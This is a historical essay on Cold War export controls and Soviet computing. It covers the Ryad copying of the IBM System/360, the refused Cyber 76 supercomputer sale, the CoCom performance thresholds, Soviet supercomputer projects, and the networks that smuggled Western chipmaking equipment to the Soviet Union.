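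Their opponents replied that changing course would waste work already done, and that IBM's software was better and could be obtained despite the embargo. East Germany was already copying the System/360 on its own. In December 1969 the radio industry minister and his advisers decided to keep IBM's architecture, and Rameev and Sulim left the project.

Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior Academy of Sciences official had leaked the decision to follow IBM about ten years earlier. Some officials may have intended this in 1964, but the participants' accounts show that the question stayed open until the end of 1969. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, conclude from declassified Soviet archives that rivalry between departments and a failure to see how much computers mattered pushed the government towards copying, and that the government ignored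 alternatives proposed by leading scientists.

Levin thinks the dispute over prototypes mattered little because the IBM, ICL and Siemens designs were so similar. But the Soviets could not get them on the same terms. A licence from ICL or Siemens might have come with engineers to teach the buyers, which the American embargo ruled out with IBM. Levin says the European licences fell through because the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time and political conflicts kept disrupting relations with the West.

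### How the copying worked

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical information, some of it public and some proprietary, helped the Soviet copyists more than its hardware did. IBM had to supply manuals to customers worldwide, and Levin remembers translations on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops. The Soviets had also legally bought a few IBM systems, which entitled them to join SHARE, the main IBM users' group, and exchange programs with other members.

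According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), the Soviet Union also secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360 computers in the mid-to-late 1960s, and East Germany got at least major parts of one the same way. The East Germans took theirs apart, measured the components, and needed at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach production prototypes. The resulting ES-1040 was the most successful of the early Ryads. It was reliable and ran an unmodified IBM operating system. The CIA attributed East Germany's success to its close cooperation with West German manufacturers.

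The Soviet engineers copied mainly the architecture and designed the machines around their own components. An abstract of *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), which Goodman wrote with N. C. Davis, called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication", because nobody had reproduced a major computer system down to its circuits.

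IBM built the System/360 from hybrid circuits, but the Ryad designers used integrated circuits that ran at different speeds. This made IBM's microcode, the built-in sequences of small steps that carry out each instruction, practically useless to them. Engineers in Minsk may have tried to use it anyway in the smallest Soviet model, the ES-1020, and the CIA thought this might explain why the first machines failed. The designers then had to write their own microcode, which added a great deal of work.

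Published work could also mislead Soviet engineers. For the larger ES-1050 they used circuit boards with twelve layers, although American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of components. Western articles had praised multilayer boards, and the CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had not noticed that American manufacturers lost enthusiasm for them after too many came out faulty. The ES-1050's circuits also ran extremely hot, and some of the machines barely worked for long periods after installation.

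Even adapting the software, which was the reason for choosing IBM, took the Soviets and their allies about as long as IBM had taken to write it. They kept the commands in English, so some computer operators had to work with a dictionary beside them.

Mikhail Rakovsky, the Soviet planning official who chaired the joint programme, said it employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers. Even so, the CIA estimated that the bloc built only about 1,700 Ryads between 1971 and 1975, or 10 to 15 per cent of what its planners had expected. The factories were short of integrated circuits, and the military had first choice of the good ones.

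### How far behind each generation came

The table pairs IBM machines with their nearest Ryad counterparts. The pairings follow the CIA's and are approximate, because no Ryad exactly matched an IBM model in speed and storage. The IBM dates are for first deliveries, and the Ryad dates are estimates of when production or deliveries began. The CIA's 1977 and 1980 papers give different years for the ES-1030.

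| IBM model | Year | Ryad counterpart | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 Model 30 | 1965 | ES-1020 (Soviet Union) | 1972 | 7 |
| System/360 Model 40 | 1965 | ES-1030 (Soviet Union) | 1972–74 | 7–9 |
| System/360 Model 50 | 1965 | ES-1040 (East Germany) | 1974 | 9 |
| System/360 Model 65 | 1965 | ES-1050 (Soviet Union) | 1976 | 11 |
| System/370, first models | 1971 | ES-1035 and ES-1060, early Ryad-2 models (Soviet Union) | 1977–78 | 6–7 |

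Larger machines lagged further behind, at least in the first generation. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the overall lag at seven to eight years for both generations, and added about four years for ordinary users because Soviet machines were fewer, lower in quality and worse value. The total of about 11 to 12 years is close to other 1985 estimates of the gap between East and West, which *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) gives as 10 to 15 years.

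The dates of first delivery also understate how far the second Soviet generation lagged behind IBM. The main advance in IBM's System/370 was virtual memory, which lets a program treat disk storage as if it were part of main memory. The Soviet Ryad-2 machines that factories were shipping in late 1979 did not yet have the software for it.

### Which parts lagged most, and what the controls had to do with it

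Goodman judged peripherals to be the weakest part of Ryad, with most of the equipment at the level IBM had reached in the mid-1960s. His later paper on the embargo's effect, *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry*, treats large scientific computers, high-capacity disks, microelectronic components, magnetic-core memory and software as separate examples. Export controls were much more workable for some of these than for others, so a single figure for the Soviet lag is a poor measure of what the embargo achieved.

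Disk storage is the strongest case for the controls. In 1985 the CIA considered the Soviet Union about ten years behind in high-performance disks and called this one of the country's most serious hardware weaknesses. Most early Ryads used either Bulgarian drives that held 7.25 megabytes or Western imports that held 30, while the planned Ryad-2 needed drives that held at least 100. Bulgaria apparently never acquired the technology to make the magnetic heads that read and write the data, and bought large numbers of them from the West, some illegally. Much of the skill needed to make such precise parts cannot be learned from a manual. Soviet buyers were still looking for this know-how in Western Europe and Japan in the mid-1980s, which suggests that the controls had kept it from them for some time.

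The controls limited the main memory of Soviet mainframes at first, but later failed. Early Ryads stored data in tiny magnetic rings, or cores, and typically had only about a quarter of the planned memory because Soviet factories could not make small enough cores. The factories then obtained core presses and test machinery in breach of CoCom's rules, and new models had more memory after 1974. By then IBM was already replacing cores with semiconductor chips, and the Soviet lag in chips depended on access to chipmaking equipment.

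The Soviets also bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, an alternative to core memory that suited military equipment because it resists radiation. The Japanese handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976, the same year the Japanese firm stopped making the product itself. Turnkey factories with full documentation, like this one, were among the transfers that Bucy's task force most wanted to stop. But the plant, which could make 120 million bits of memory a year, made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese machinery.

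The longest lag was in magnetic tape drives. In the mid-1980s the Eastern bloc's best drives matched equipment that IBM had released in 1966, a gap of 18 years. The embargo probably explains little of this, since the Soviet Union was importing magnetic tape from the United States and Western Europe in the 1970s. Goodman's explanation was that planners judged a computer factory chiefly by how many central processors it made, so its managers gave peripherals a lower priority.

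The embargo could do least about software. Goodman saw no effective way to keep IBM's programs from the Soviet bloc, and thought that a serious attempt would have harmed the United States more. Copying a microprocessor would take a Soviet team one to four years, by the CIA's estimate, while even a novice could copy a program at once. The Soviet Union was nevertheless five to ten years behind in large software systems that served many users. Time magazine reported that the airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers in 1975, for about $5 million each, to handle international reservations. In 1980, the CIA saw no sign that Soviet programmers were applying what they could have learned from such systems.

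Service after delivery was also poor, and export controls were not the cause. Soviet installations needed, on average, two and a half to three times as many people to run a computer as Western ones did, and they ran it for only 11 or 12 hours a day.

### The CIA's explanation in 1985

In 1985 the CIA gave nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, all of them domestic. Central planners could not respond when designs changed, so factories ran short of components. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work. Managers put production quotas before quality and had little incentive to risk anything new, and institutes sometimes designed products that factories could not make. Soviet engineers had been late to adopt computer-aided design, partly because they lacked good computers. Customers got poor support, and ministries and institutes quarrelled. Some officials also feared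 that widespread use of computers would weaken the state's control over information.

Export controls are not on this list, which counts against any claim that the embargo was the main cause of the lag. The embargo could still have made the lag worse. The same paper says that the Soviets could have narrowed particular gaps, at least temporarily, if they had obtained complete factories or detailed production know-how, and that their future progress would depend heavily on acquiring Western and Japanese technology.

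The Soviet military was only partly denied the computers it needed. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough for its high-priority military and civilian projects, and that the shortages fell on everybody else, including its Eastern European allies. Ordinary factories and offices therefore went without much of the computing they needed. But the lack of very fast machines and large disks had probably delayed or weakened military work on missile defence and on command systems that had to handle a lot of data quickly.

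### Did copying keep the Soviet Union in second place?

Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that the 1967 decision crippled original Soviet research and made progress in computing depend on the country's adversaries. She quotes Sulim's later verdict: "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." But Sulim had backed the British and German machines in 1969, so he may have regretted choosing IBM over ICL rather than the decision to copy. Soviet design work also continued outside Ryad, which accounted for only about 17 per cent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. Some of the other machines also followed American designs, however.

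The decision in the late 1960s to copy the System/360 looks sensible as a way of getting usable computers soon. Before Ryad, the Soviet Union had good processors but almost no software that an ordinary enterprise could use, so it had little to lose by copying. By 1979, Goodman wrote, several thousand Ryads were in operation, and Soviet users could generally get disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters for the first time. The bloc had also gained access to software that had cost IBM and its customers several billion dollars. Levin says that nobody in the country would then have seriously tried to write comparable system software from scratch.

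The second round of copying, for Ryad-2, is harder to defend. To stay compatible, its designers had to wait for IBM to release new machines and then study them. Soviet users had to keep their computers for about seven years to recover the investment, while IBM kept releasing newer ones. In 1980 the CIA expected the gap with the West, about seven years in the mid-1970s, to grow, and thought Soviet computers of the late 1980s would be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

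Japanese companies also adopted IBM's architecture, and Goodman considered them the most successful of all those who did. They had to win customers from IBM, which gave them a reason to improve on what they copied. Japan also belonged to CoCom, so the embargo did not keep them from American components and know-how. Their success shows that a copyist can catch up, but because they had both advantages, it does not reveal how much of the Soviet failure to do so came from central planning and how much from the embargo.

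## Supercomputers: the refused Cyber 76 and the performance limits

Ryad gave Soviet enterprises computers for accounts and stock records, but weapons designers, code-breakers and weather forecasters needed very fast arithmetic. A supercomputer is built for that work and is among the fastest machines of its day. Bucy's task force had advised officials to guard know-how more than products, but that advice fits supercomputers badly because an institute that owns one can run its calculations even if its engineers never learn to build another.

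### The Cyber 76 application

In 1977 the US Commerce Department refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76. Soviet buyers had been trying to get the machine for three years and said they wanted it for a UN-sponsored worldwide weather-forecasting system. Time put the machine's price at $13 million and its speed at up to 12 million operations a second. The largest Ryad, not yet in use, was designed for 1.5 million operations a second.

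The Cyber 76 was fast, but it was essentially Control Data's 7600, introduced in 1969, under a later name. In 1976 Cray Research brought out the Cray-1, with a peak speed of 160 million floating-point operations a second. (Floating-point arithmetic handles very large and very small numbers together, as most scientific work requires.) The United States was therefore refusing to sell an eight-year-old design that its own laboratories could already replace with a much faster machine.

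As safeguards, Control Data offered to have its own technicians look after the machine in Moscow and to program it to raise an alarm at the first attempt to change its task. Defense Department scientists still objected. They knew that American agencies used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret data from satellites passing over the Soviet Union, decipher codes and analyse tracking reports on Soviet submarines.

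Critics outside the government thought such computers would also improve Soviet missile defences, multiple warheads and missile guidance. One critic, Miles Costick, and Representative Robert Dornan persuaded 309 members of Congress to ask President Carter to stop the sale. In a report for the Heritage Foundation, Costick (1977) ranked computing among the technologies that mattered most to weapons and intelligence work. Carter had favoured the sale at first, but he changed his mind and the Commerce Department denied the licence.

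The safeguards were weaker than they sounded. A technician can see that a computer is busy but cannot easily tell what a program is for. Weather models and simulations of nuclear explosions can look alike because both calculate how fluids move. The Soviet government could also have sent the technicians home and kept the computer. But the machine needed constant maintenance and foreign spare parts, which gave Control Data some leverage over the buyers.

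Opponents also feared that the Soviets would copy the machine. Bohdan Szuprowicz, a consultant on Soviet computers, told Time that the Soviets seemed to be collecting single examples of the best Western machines as patterns for their own. He expected a Cyber 76 to help them with the BESM-10, an overdue computer planned to perform 15 million operations a second. But Wolcott found in *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), a doctoral dissertation on Soviet supercomputers, that Soviet officials had passed over the BESM-10 around 1973. The radio industry ministry could not produce both the BESM-10 and a rival design, El'brus, which had more powerful backers.

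Carl Hammer, a computer scientist at the American firm Sperry Univac who often visited Soviet installations, thought Soviet computer designers were nearly as good as American ones. The Soviets were further behind in making chips, on which they could put no more than 2,000 components when American engineers could put 10,000 to 50,000. Soviet engineers could not have learned much about making chips from a Cyber 76, because Control Data had built it from individual transistors. The case for refusing the sale rested on what the Soviets could calculate with the machine.

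### The sales that officials approved

The United States allowed sales of large computers to the Soviet Union when their intended use was less worrying. Aeroflot got two Univacs for reservations, and the Kama River truck factory also got an American system. A review board with members from State, Defense, Commerce, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA compared a third large sale with these two. In its report, now among the CIA's released papers, the board expressed "serious doubts" about approving the third sale.

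The board gave three reasons. The system would be easier to divert than the other two. The KGB, the Soviet security service, would probably use it to improve its surveillance, and nobody could prevent this. Approval would set a precedent for selling the Soviet Union very large computers designed around databases.

A presidential decision from the détente years, also in the CIA's collection, shows that the White House was unsure about safeguards too. The president eased the rules on computer exports and wanted less paperwork for licence applications. He also ordered studies of which safeguards were effective and affordable and how to control technical information, training and software. The decision released know-how for electromechanical peripherals unless another rule embargoed it.

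When Control Data sold a Cyber 172 to China in 1976, officials accepted an on-site technician as a sufficient safeguard. A few months later, they did not accept the company's offer to station technicians in Moscow with the larger Cyber 76. The buyer and the politics were different, but the Cyber 76 was also faster, and officials who distrusted promises about how a computer would be used had good reason to rely instead on a performance limit they could measure.

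By 1990 the controls had become much more permissive. That August, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, the Commerce Department licensed the sale of six Control Data mainframes, worth $32 million, for analysing the safety of Soviet civilian nuclear reactors. Control Data said they were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets*, 1990). The company had applied the previous November, so approval took nine months even though the government wanted to allow the sale.

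### Turning speed into a licensing limit

A performance threshold is the computing speed above which a machine needs an export licence. With a threshold, officials do not have to judge a buyer's intentions, and manufacturers can tell from their own specifications whether they need to apply. But "operations a second" is an imprecise measure, because one computer may add two short whole numbers in one operation while another multiplies two long fractions. Regulators therefore needed a formula to compare different designs.

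Until 1991 CoCom used the processing data rate, measured in millions of bits a second. In simplified form it was:

processing data rate = bits of instructions and data handled ÷ time taken

The regulations calculated this rate for a fixed mix of additions and multiplications. If a computer performs a million operations a second and each handles 64 bits, counting the instruction and the numbers it works on, its rate is about 64 million bits a second.

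A designer could raise a computer's score on this measure by using longer instructions, without making the computer any more useful. The measure also suited the newest supercomputers poorly. In a vector machine such as the Cray-1, one instruction starts a series of calculations on a row of numbers, so the number of bits in the instructions is a poor guide to how much arithmetic the machine does.

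CoCom's core list of 1991 replaced the processing data rate with composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations a second (Mtops). The calculation has two stages. The first rates each processor separately:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

R is the number of operations the processor can complete per second, and L adjusts for the length of the numbers. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, so a processor limited to 32 bits is rated two-thirds as high for the same number of operations. The present American formula for AI chips also takes into account speed and the number of bits in each operation.

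The second stage combines the processors, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + C₃TP₃ + …

The factor C is 0.75 for processors that share a memory, because processors lose time coordinating when they work together. For processors that do not share a memory, C is usually lower and depends on the number of processors and the speed of their connections. Two processors that share a memory and are rated at 100 Mtops each therefore make a computer rated at 175 Mtops, and four make one rated at 325.

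The main limits rose as follows. The 1990 figure uses the older measure and is not comparable with the others.

| Date | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | 275 million bits a second | CoCom freed computers below this rate |
| September 1991 | 12.5 Mtops | CoCom's core list controlled computers above this level |
| April 1994 | 1,000 Mtops | The United States stopped requiring individual licences below this level for most civilian buyers in Russia and China |
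| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops | The United States raised the civilian limit again, and set 2,000 for military buyers |

The United States and Japan, which made nearly all the world's supercomputers, also agreed on a separate, higher performance threshold, above which they demanded safeguards even from many friendly countries. They set it at 195 Mtops in 1991 and raised it to 1,500 in 1994.

### How soon a fixed limit goes out of date

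Suppose officials fix a limit at 12 million operations a second, the speed of the Cyber 76, when an ordinary large computer manages 1.5 million, the speed of the top Ryad. Suppose also that ordinary computers double in speed every two years. They reach 3 million after two years, 6 million after four and 12 million after six. After eight years they run at twice the limit. In general:

years until overtaken = 2 × log₂(limit ÷ ordinary speed)

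A limit set at ten times the ordinary speed lasts about 6.6 years, and one set at a hundred times lasts about 13.3. Officials who want a limit to last a long time must therefore set it so high that it covers almost nothing at first. If they set it lower, they must keep raising it, and each doubling adds only two years. CoCom's unanimity rule made each increase harder to agree on.

Technical progress explains only a small part of the increases in the 1990s. Between September 1991 and January 1996, the performance limit for civilian buyers in Moscow rose 560-fold. Doubling every two years would have raised it four- to fivefold. The rest came mainly from the end of the Cold War and pressure from American manufacturers seeking sales.

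The military value of denying a country computers depends on how fast its own machines improve, and rated speed is a poor guide to that. The largest version of the first El'brus, with ten processors, had a rated peak of 12 million instructions a second. By that measure the Soviet Union had matched the refused Cyber 76 by about 1980, but the people who had to use El'brus had a very different experience.

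A limit on single machines has another weakness because a buyer can join several permitted ones together. An appendix to Wolcott's dissertation examines whether high-performance computing could still be controlled in the early 1990s. His test cases were Intel's parallel computers, systems built from transputers (chips designed to be linked together) and clusters of IBM workstations. All of these got their speed from parts that manufacturers also sold for ordinary uses.

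### What Soviet designers built instead

Wolcott had unusually good access. He drew on about a hundred interviews and on Soviet technical literature that his research group at the University of Arizona had collected over many years. He visited nearly all the institutes he described, and returned to the main ones several times from 1989. Participants checked his principal case studies, and his group tested some of the machines. He conceded that there might be secret military computers he knew nothing about.

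The table combines his figures with those in *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* (Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott, 1989). Speeds are rated peaks, which users rarely reached, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Several dates are approximate.

| Machine | Work began | Production began | Rated peak | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6 | 1959 | 1966 | 1 MIPS | more than 350 |
| AS-6 | 1969 | 1975 | 5 MIPS | about 15 |
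| El'brus-1 | 1970 | about 1980 | 12 MIPS | 10–50 in use in 1989 |
| El'brus-2 | 1970 | about 1985 | 125 MIPS | several tens |
| PS-2000 | 1976 | about 1981 | 200 MIPS, on short numbers | about 200 |
| Elektronika SSBIS | 1980 | prototype in 1989 | – | – |

The BESM-6 remained the standard computer of Soviet science for about two decades. It was reliable by Soviet standards, thousands of programmers knew it, and little else was available. Engineers built a processor, the SVS-1, that let El'brus installations run BESM-6 programs two or three times as fast. Goodman and colleagues suspected that many El'brus sites used little besides the SVS-1.

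El'brus was supposed to succeed it. Its designers at the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow borrowed many ideas from the American firm Burroughs but did not copy its machines. They wanted several processors working together, high reliability and programs that would still run on later models. Most of the finished computers went to closed sites, including the nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 and the mission control centre for spaceflight, and ordinary scientists rarely had access to one.

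The PS-2000, built in eastern Ukraine, was the main exception to the pattern of late delivery. It had up to 64 simple processing elements that all carried out the same instruction on different data, which suits the analysis of seismic surveys for oil and gas. Its designers had a prototype within four years of receiving funding and had the machine in production a year later. But it worked on 24-bit numbers, which were too short for much scientific work, and it was hard to program.

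American embargoes helped the PS-2000 find customers. Under Carter and Reagan, the Soviet oil and gas ministries found it difficult or impossible to buy Western computers and keep them running, just as the leadership was pushing hard for more oil and gas. The United States did not want this effect, but it was limited to a machine that suited a narrow set of tasks.

The Elektronika SSBIS, nicknamed the "Red Cray", was the most direct response to the Cray-1. Vladimir Mel'nikov, formerly chief engineer of the BESM-6, began work on it in 1980. His team wanted it to be nearly compatible with the Cray-1, but they lacked detailed descriptions of how Cray had built it and also wanted to improve some of its instructions. The first prototype was ready in 1989, 13 years after the Cray-1.

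### Why the projects ran late

Wolcott attributes the delays mostly to domestic causes. The El'brus designers tried to advance everything at once, from chips and circuit boards to cables, cooling and power supplies, and the work involved hundreds of enterprises. The institute's high-performance projects received more than 100 million roubles a year, but only 25 to 30 per cent stayed at the institute, and the rest went to other organisations to develop the parts.

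The institute's director had to negotiate with each factory through a chain of officials that sometimes reached the Communist Party's Central Committee. Factory managers had little reason to retool, because they had production quotas to meet and already had more orders than they could fill. Most parts had only one supplier, so if a factory was slow, the designers could only wait or complain to someone more senior.

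Chips caused the most trouble. The institute designed El'brus around fast chips that were functional duplicates of a Motorola series. Soviet factories produced the first samples in 1972 or 1973 but could not make them in quantity soon enough, so the El'brus-1 had to use slower ones. For the El'brus-2, the engineers packed eight to ten of the fast chips into a single module. At first they reportedly had to replace about five modules a day. Switching a processor on and off tended to break the chips, and by one estimate this added a year or more to testing.

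The next generation of chips did no better at first. In 1985 the factory built several El'brus-2s that did not work, reportedly because the chips overheated and cracked their ceramic frames. The machine became acceptably reliable only in 1989, nearly two decades after its designers started work on it.

The PS-2000 team avoided most of this by using chips that were already in production. The PS-2100, a later version, needed new chips and took at least 50 per cent longer to develop, even though its design was a straightforward extension of the PS-2000's.

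Wolcott's account gives more space to Soviet factories than to embargoed components, but the two are connected. He attributed the need for a separate Soviet supply industry to both CoCom's security controls and the Soviet Union's own. The embargo did not keep Motorola's design from the Soviets, who had already duplicated it, but they lacked a dependable supply of working chips. If they had been free to order such chips by the thousand from American or Japanese firms, they could have avoided some of the worst delays to El'brus.

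There are two reasons not to overstate this. Soviet military customers often refused to rely on Western systems for critical work, so they might have insisted on domestic chips anyway. Money was also short. Around 1988 the institute acquired the technology for 20-layer circuit boards through a joint venture with a Swiss firm, but the government cut its foreign currency allocation before the factories could install it.

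Goodman and colleagues described another obstacle, the split between the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the research on fast computers, and the industrial ministries, which owned the factories. The ministries often had to rework Academy designs before they could produce them. In April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called supercomputers a "top priority task". Two years later Soviet scientists were still short of disk storage, spare parts and even printer paper.

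### The CIA's estimate of total Soviet computing power

In September 1986, CIA analysts estimated the Soviet Union's total scientific computing power. Their memorandum, *Total Soviet Computing Power*, is listed in the CIA's *The Princeton Collection* (2001), an index of declassified papers. They put the total at between 1 and 10 Cray-1s, or about 1 per cent of the American total. Acquiring one Cray-1 would therefore have increased Soviet capacity by between 10 and 100 per cent.

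The percentages follow from the range, because one more Cray-1 would double a stock equal to one Cray-1 and increase a stock equal to ten by 10 per cent. If the 1 per cent share holds across the range, the American total was between 100 and 1,000 Cray-1s.

To estimate computing power in "Cray-1 equivalents", an analyst counts the machines of each type, multiplies by their speed on scientific work and divides by the speed of a Cray-1. Western analysts were unsure even of the count. In 1979 Goodman knew of just over 150 BESM-6s, and ten years later he and his colleagues put the number at about 200. Wolcott, using Soviet sources, found more than 350. In 1989 Goodman and his colleagues thought three or four El'brus-2s might be in use, but factories had built several tens, though not all of them worked well.

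Speeds are even harder to estimate than the number of machines, because deciding how far to discount a machine's rated speed can change the total more than any error in counting. A hundred PS-2000s at their full rated speed would equal 125 Cray-1s, far above the CIA's upper figure. Either the analysts did not know how many PS-2000s there were, or they discounted them heavily because such short numbers are of little use for most scientific calculation.

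Wolcott's later figures allow a rough check of the CIA's estimate. The 350 BESM-6s could together perform about 350 million instructions a second. The 60 to 100 SVS-1 processors, at 2.5 to 3.5 million each, add between 150 and 350 million. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, which overstates the Soviet machines' performance, the total equals three or four Cray-1s at peak speed. This total excludes the El'brus computers and includes some BESM-6s that had probably worn out by 1986. But it falls well inside the CIA's range, so the estimate was probably about right in scale.

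Other American assessments reached similar conclusions. An earlier one, which the National Security Archive has published, found that the Soviet Union's many computers added up to "only a modest total computing power". In March 1985 the CIA expected the American lead in computers to grow slightly over the rest of the decade, but thought the Soviets might close or design around particular gaps for their most important projects.

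National totals of computing power are not enough to judge the refusals, because they don't show who got to use the machines, and in the Soviet Union weapons designers came first. A Cray-1 that stayed in a weather bureau might have doubled the country's scientific computing without adding anything to its weapons work. The same machine diverted to Arzamas-16 could have given one laboratory more usable computing power than Soviet industry had managed to supply to all its laboratories combined. Because the Soviet stock of computing power was so small and Western firms sold supercomputers one at a time to customers they knew, refusing a single sale could make a real difference.

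## Microelectronics: how chipmaking equipment reached the Soviet Union

Soviet factories had made samples of chips modelled on Motorola's by 1973, but the designers of the El'brus computer waited years to get them in quantity. Soviet officials tried to move from samples to mass production by buying the machines that Western chipmakers used. CoCom's members embargoed many of the best of these machines, so the buyers relied on intelligence officers, front companies and dealers willing to falsify export forms.

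### What a chip plant needs

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the connections between them. Workers build it in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, they shine light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating. They etch the pattern into the surface and then heat the wafer in a furnace with traces of other elements, which change how the silicon conducts electricity.

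The table shows the stages and some of the Western equipment the Soviet Union obtained for each. It combines two lists. Lara Baker, a computer specialist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, drew up one from a smuggling network's paperwork and described it in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearings, *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982). The other comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

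| Stage | What the plant does | Western equipment obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Pulls a single crystal from melted silicon and slices it | Crystal pullers, saws |
| Masks | Draws the circuit and makes a mask for each layer | Design computers, plotters, pattern generators, photorepeaters |
| Layers | Grows oxide, prints and etches the pattern, treats the silicon | Oxidation systems, mask aligners, diffusion furnaces |
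| Assembly | Cuts up the wafer, attaches gold wires, seals each chip in a package | Scribers, bonders, packaging equipment |
| Testing | Finds the circuits that work, on the wafer and after packaging | Circuit testers |

The Soviet Union had strong theoretical research and, in Baker's judgement, could make a few of almost any product if its leaders devoted enough resources to it. But it could not reliably produce good chips in large quantities. Baker attributed this to poor process control and quality assurance, and to difficulty making the tools needed to build chipmaking equipment. Some machines had no Soviet substitute. For example, only a handful of firms, all Western, made the high-pressure oxidation systems that Baker considered essential to a modern plant.

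Small lapses in quality do great damage in chipmaking because their effects compound from step to step. Suppose a chip takes 100 steps and a fault at any one of them ruins it. A plant that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time produces about 37 good chips in every 100, but fewer than one if that rate falls to 95 per cent.

### The shopping lists

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons and ran the main programme for acquiring Western technology. Design bureaus in twelve industries told the VPK what they wanted, and its staff turned the requests into numbered requirements, each with a priority, a spending limit and the names of the agencies that were to fill it. Some entries also named the Western firm or person who had the item. Each year the VPK issued 3,000 to 5,000 new or renewed requirements and reserved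 about half a billion roubles to pay for them.

One requirement from the early 1980s was for a memory-chip tester made by Fairchild, an American firm. The electronics ministry wanted to copy it, and the VPK told the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade to obtain one. They did, and Soviet engineers based their own tester on its design, which saved several hundred person-years of work.

The KGB's Directorate T handled this work with about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, who usually posed as science attachés or trade officials. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad and expected all of them to collect technology. For several of the main weapons industries, the GRU filled between two and ten times as many requirements as the KGB did. Eastern European services also worked from Soviet lists, often in return for economic concessions. Their officers attracted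 less suspicion than Soviet ones and, in some countries, could travel more freely. Polish intelligence paid an American radar engineer, William Bell, about $110,000 for secret documents. He recalled that its officers knew the identification numbers of the papers they wanted.

The VPK mostly wanted single examples to study. A second programme, under the Ministry of Foreign Trade, bought equipment in bulk for Soviet production lines, and most of the chipmaking machines seem to have come this way. The ministry unit in charge grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983, most of them intelligence officers. The unit hired independent dealers, signed contracts with them in Moscow and paid by letter of credit. The dealers set up front companies, bought the equipment and arranged shipping, so Soviet officials ran little risk. American intelligence identified more than 300 firms in over 30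 countries that took part in such diversions. Since 2022, smugglers have used similar chains of companies to get AI chips to China.

In one year in the early 1970s, these buyers obtained 30 crystal pullers, 99 diffusion furnaces, 10 mask aligners and three circuit testers. The next year they added 24 pullers, 64 furnaces, one tester and some mask-making equipment. By the early 1980s the total had passed 2,500 major pieces of equipment, some of which had not been under export control.

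American officials described the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology as a single, centrally planned campaign. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry used Soviet archives to show that ministries, factories and intelligence departments often competed for the same Western computers and bid against each other. A truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM machine. Both accounts can be true, because the VPK could give its collectors precise orders without being able to stop the rest of the economy from seeking the same goods.

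### Equipping a factory, 1975–1980

John Marshall, a chemist who had founded several chip companies in California, saw an early stage of the Soviet effort to acquire chipmaking equipment. In the winter of 1975 he went to Moscow twice as a consultant to Richard Müller, a West German dealer. Müller had told him that the Soviets wanted to make electronic watches. The technical people Marshall met were poorly trained, but they had detailed literature on the American machines they wanted. He concluded from their questions that the Soviets had already built a chip plant, now had to equip it, and meant to make much more than watches. He stopped working with Müller and later testified against the Californian who had introduced them.

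Another West German, the electronics engineer Werner Bruchhausen, supplied much of what such a plant needed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *West German ‘Techno Bandit’ Did ‘Tremendous Harm,’ Prosecutor Says*, he set up two companies in Marina del Rey, California, in October 1974 and changed their names twice in six years. Anatoli Maluta and Sabina Tittel bought equipment for him there, mostly under the name Continental Technology Corporation. The firms shipped it to Switzerland, West Germany or Austria, and other companies sent it on to the Soviet Union. Prosecutors counted at least 13 attempted exports between 1978 and 1980, beginning with a Data General computer in November 1978.

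The US Customs Service asked Baker to work out what the network had sold. He examined about 400 air waybills, the documents that travel with air freight, and saw invoices made out to the main Soviet importer of electronics. The buyers had ordered production equipment in 1978 and 1979 and mostly test equipment in 1979 and 1980. Baker told the senators that the purchases together included at least one complete medium-sized plant. He had no doubt that the goods had reached the Soviet Union, and a defence lawyer accepted his findings without calling him to testify. But Baker had inferred the plant's existence from the paperwork, and he was describing what it should be able to make.

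The dates also suggest that the Soviets were running late, unless Bruchhausen was equipping a different plant from the one Marshall had heard about. Marshall had expected them to be ready for test equipment by 1977. Baker said this agreed "precisely" with the invoices, but the invoices show the test equipment arriving two or three years later.

A grand jury indicted Bruchhausen, Maluta and Tittel in August 1981, and the two in California went to prison. By then, as Senator Sam Nunn pointed out, the Soviets had received virtually everything they wanted. Baker replied that the network had still been going "full steam ahead" when the authorities shut it down, so they had at least cut off later orders. He was more troubled that no intelligence officer had ever asked him about the invoices, which he thought were a guide to what Soviet industry lacked.

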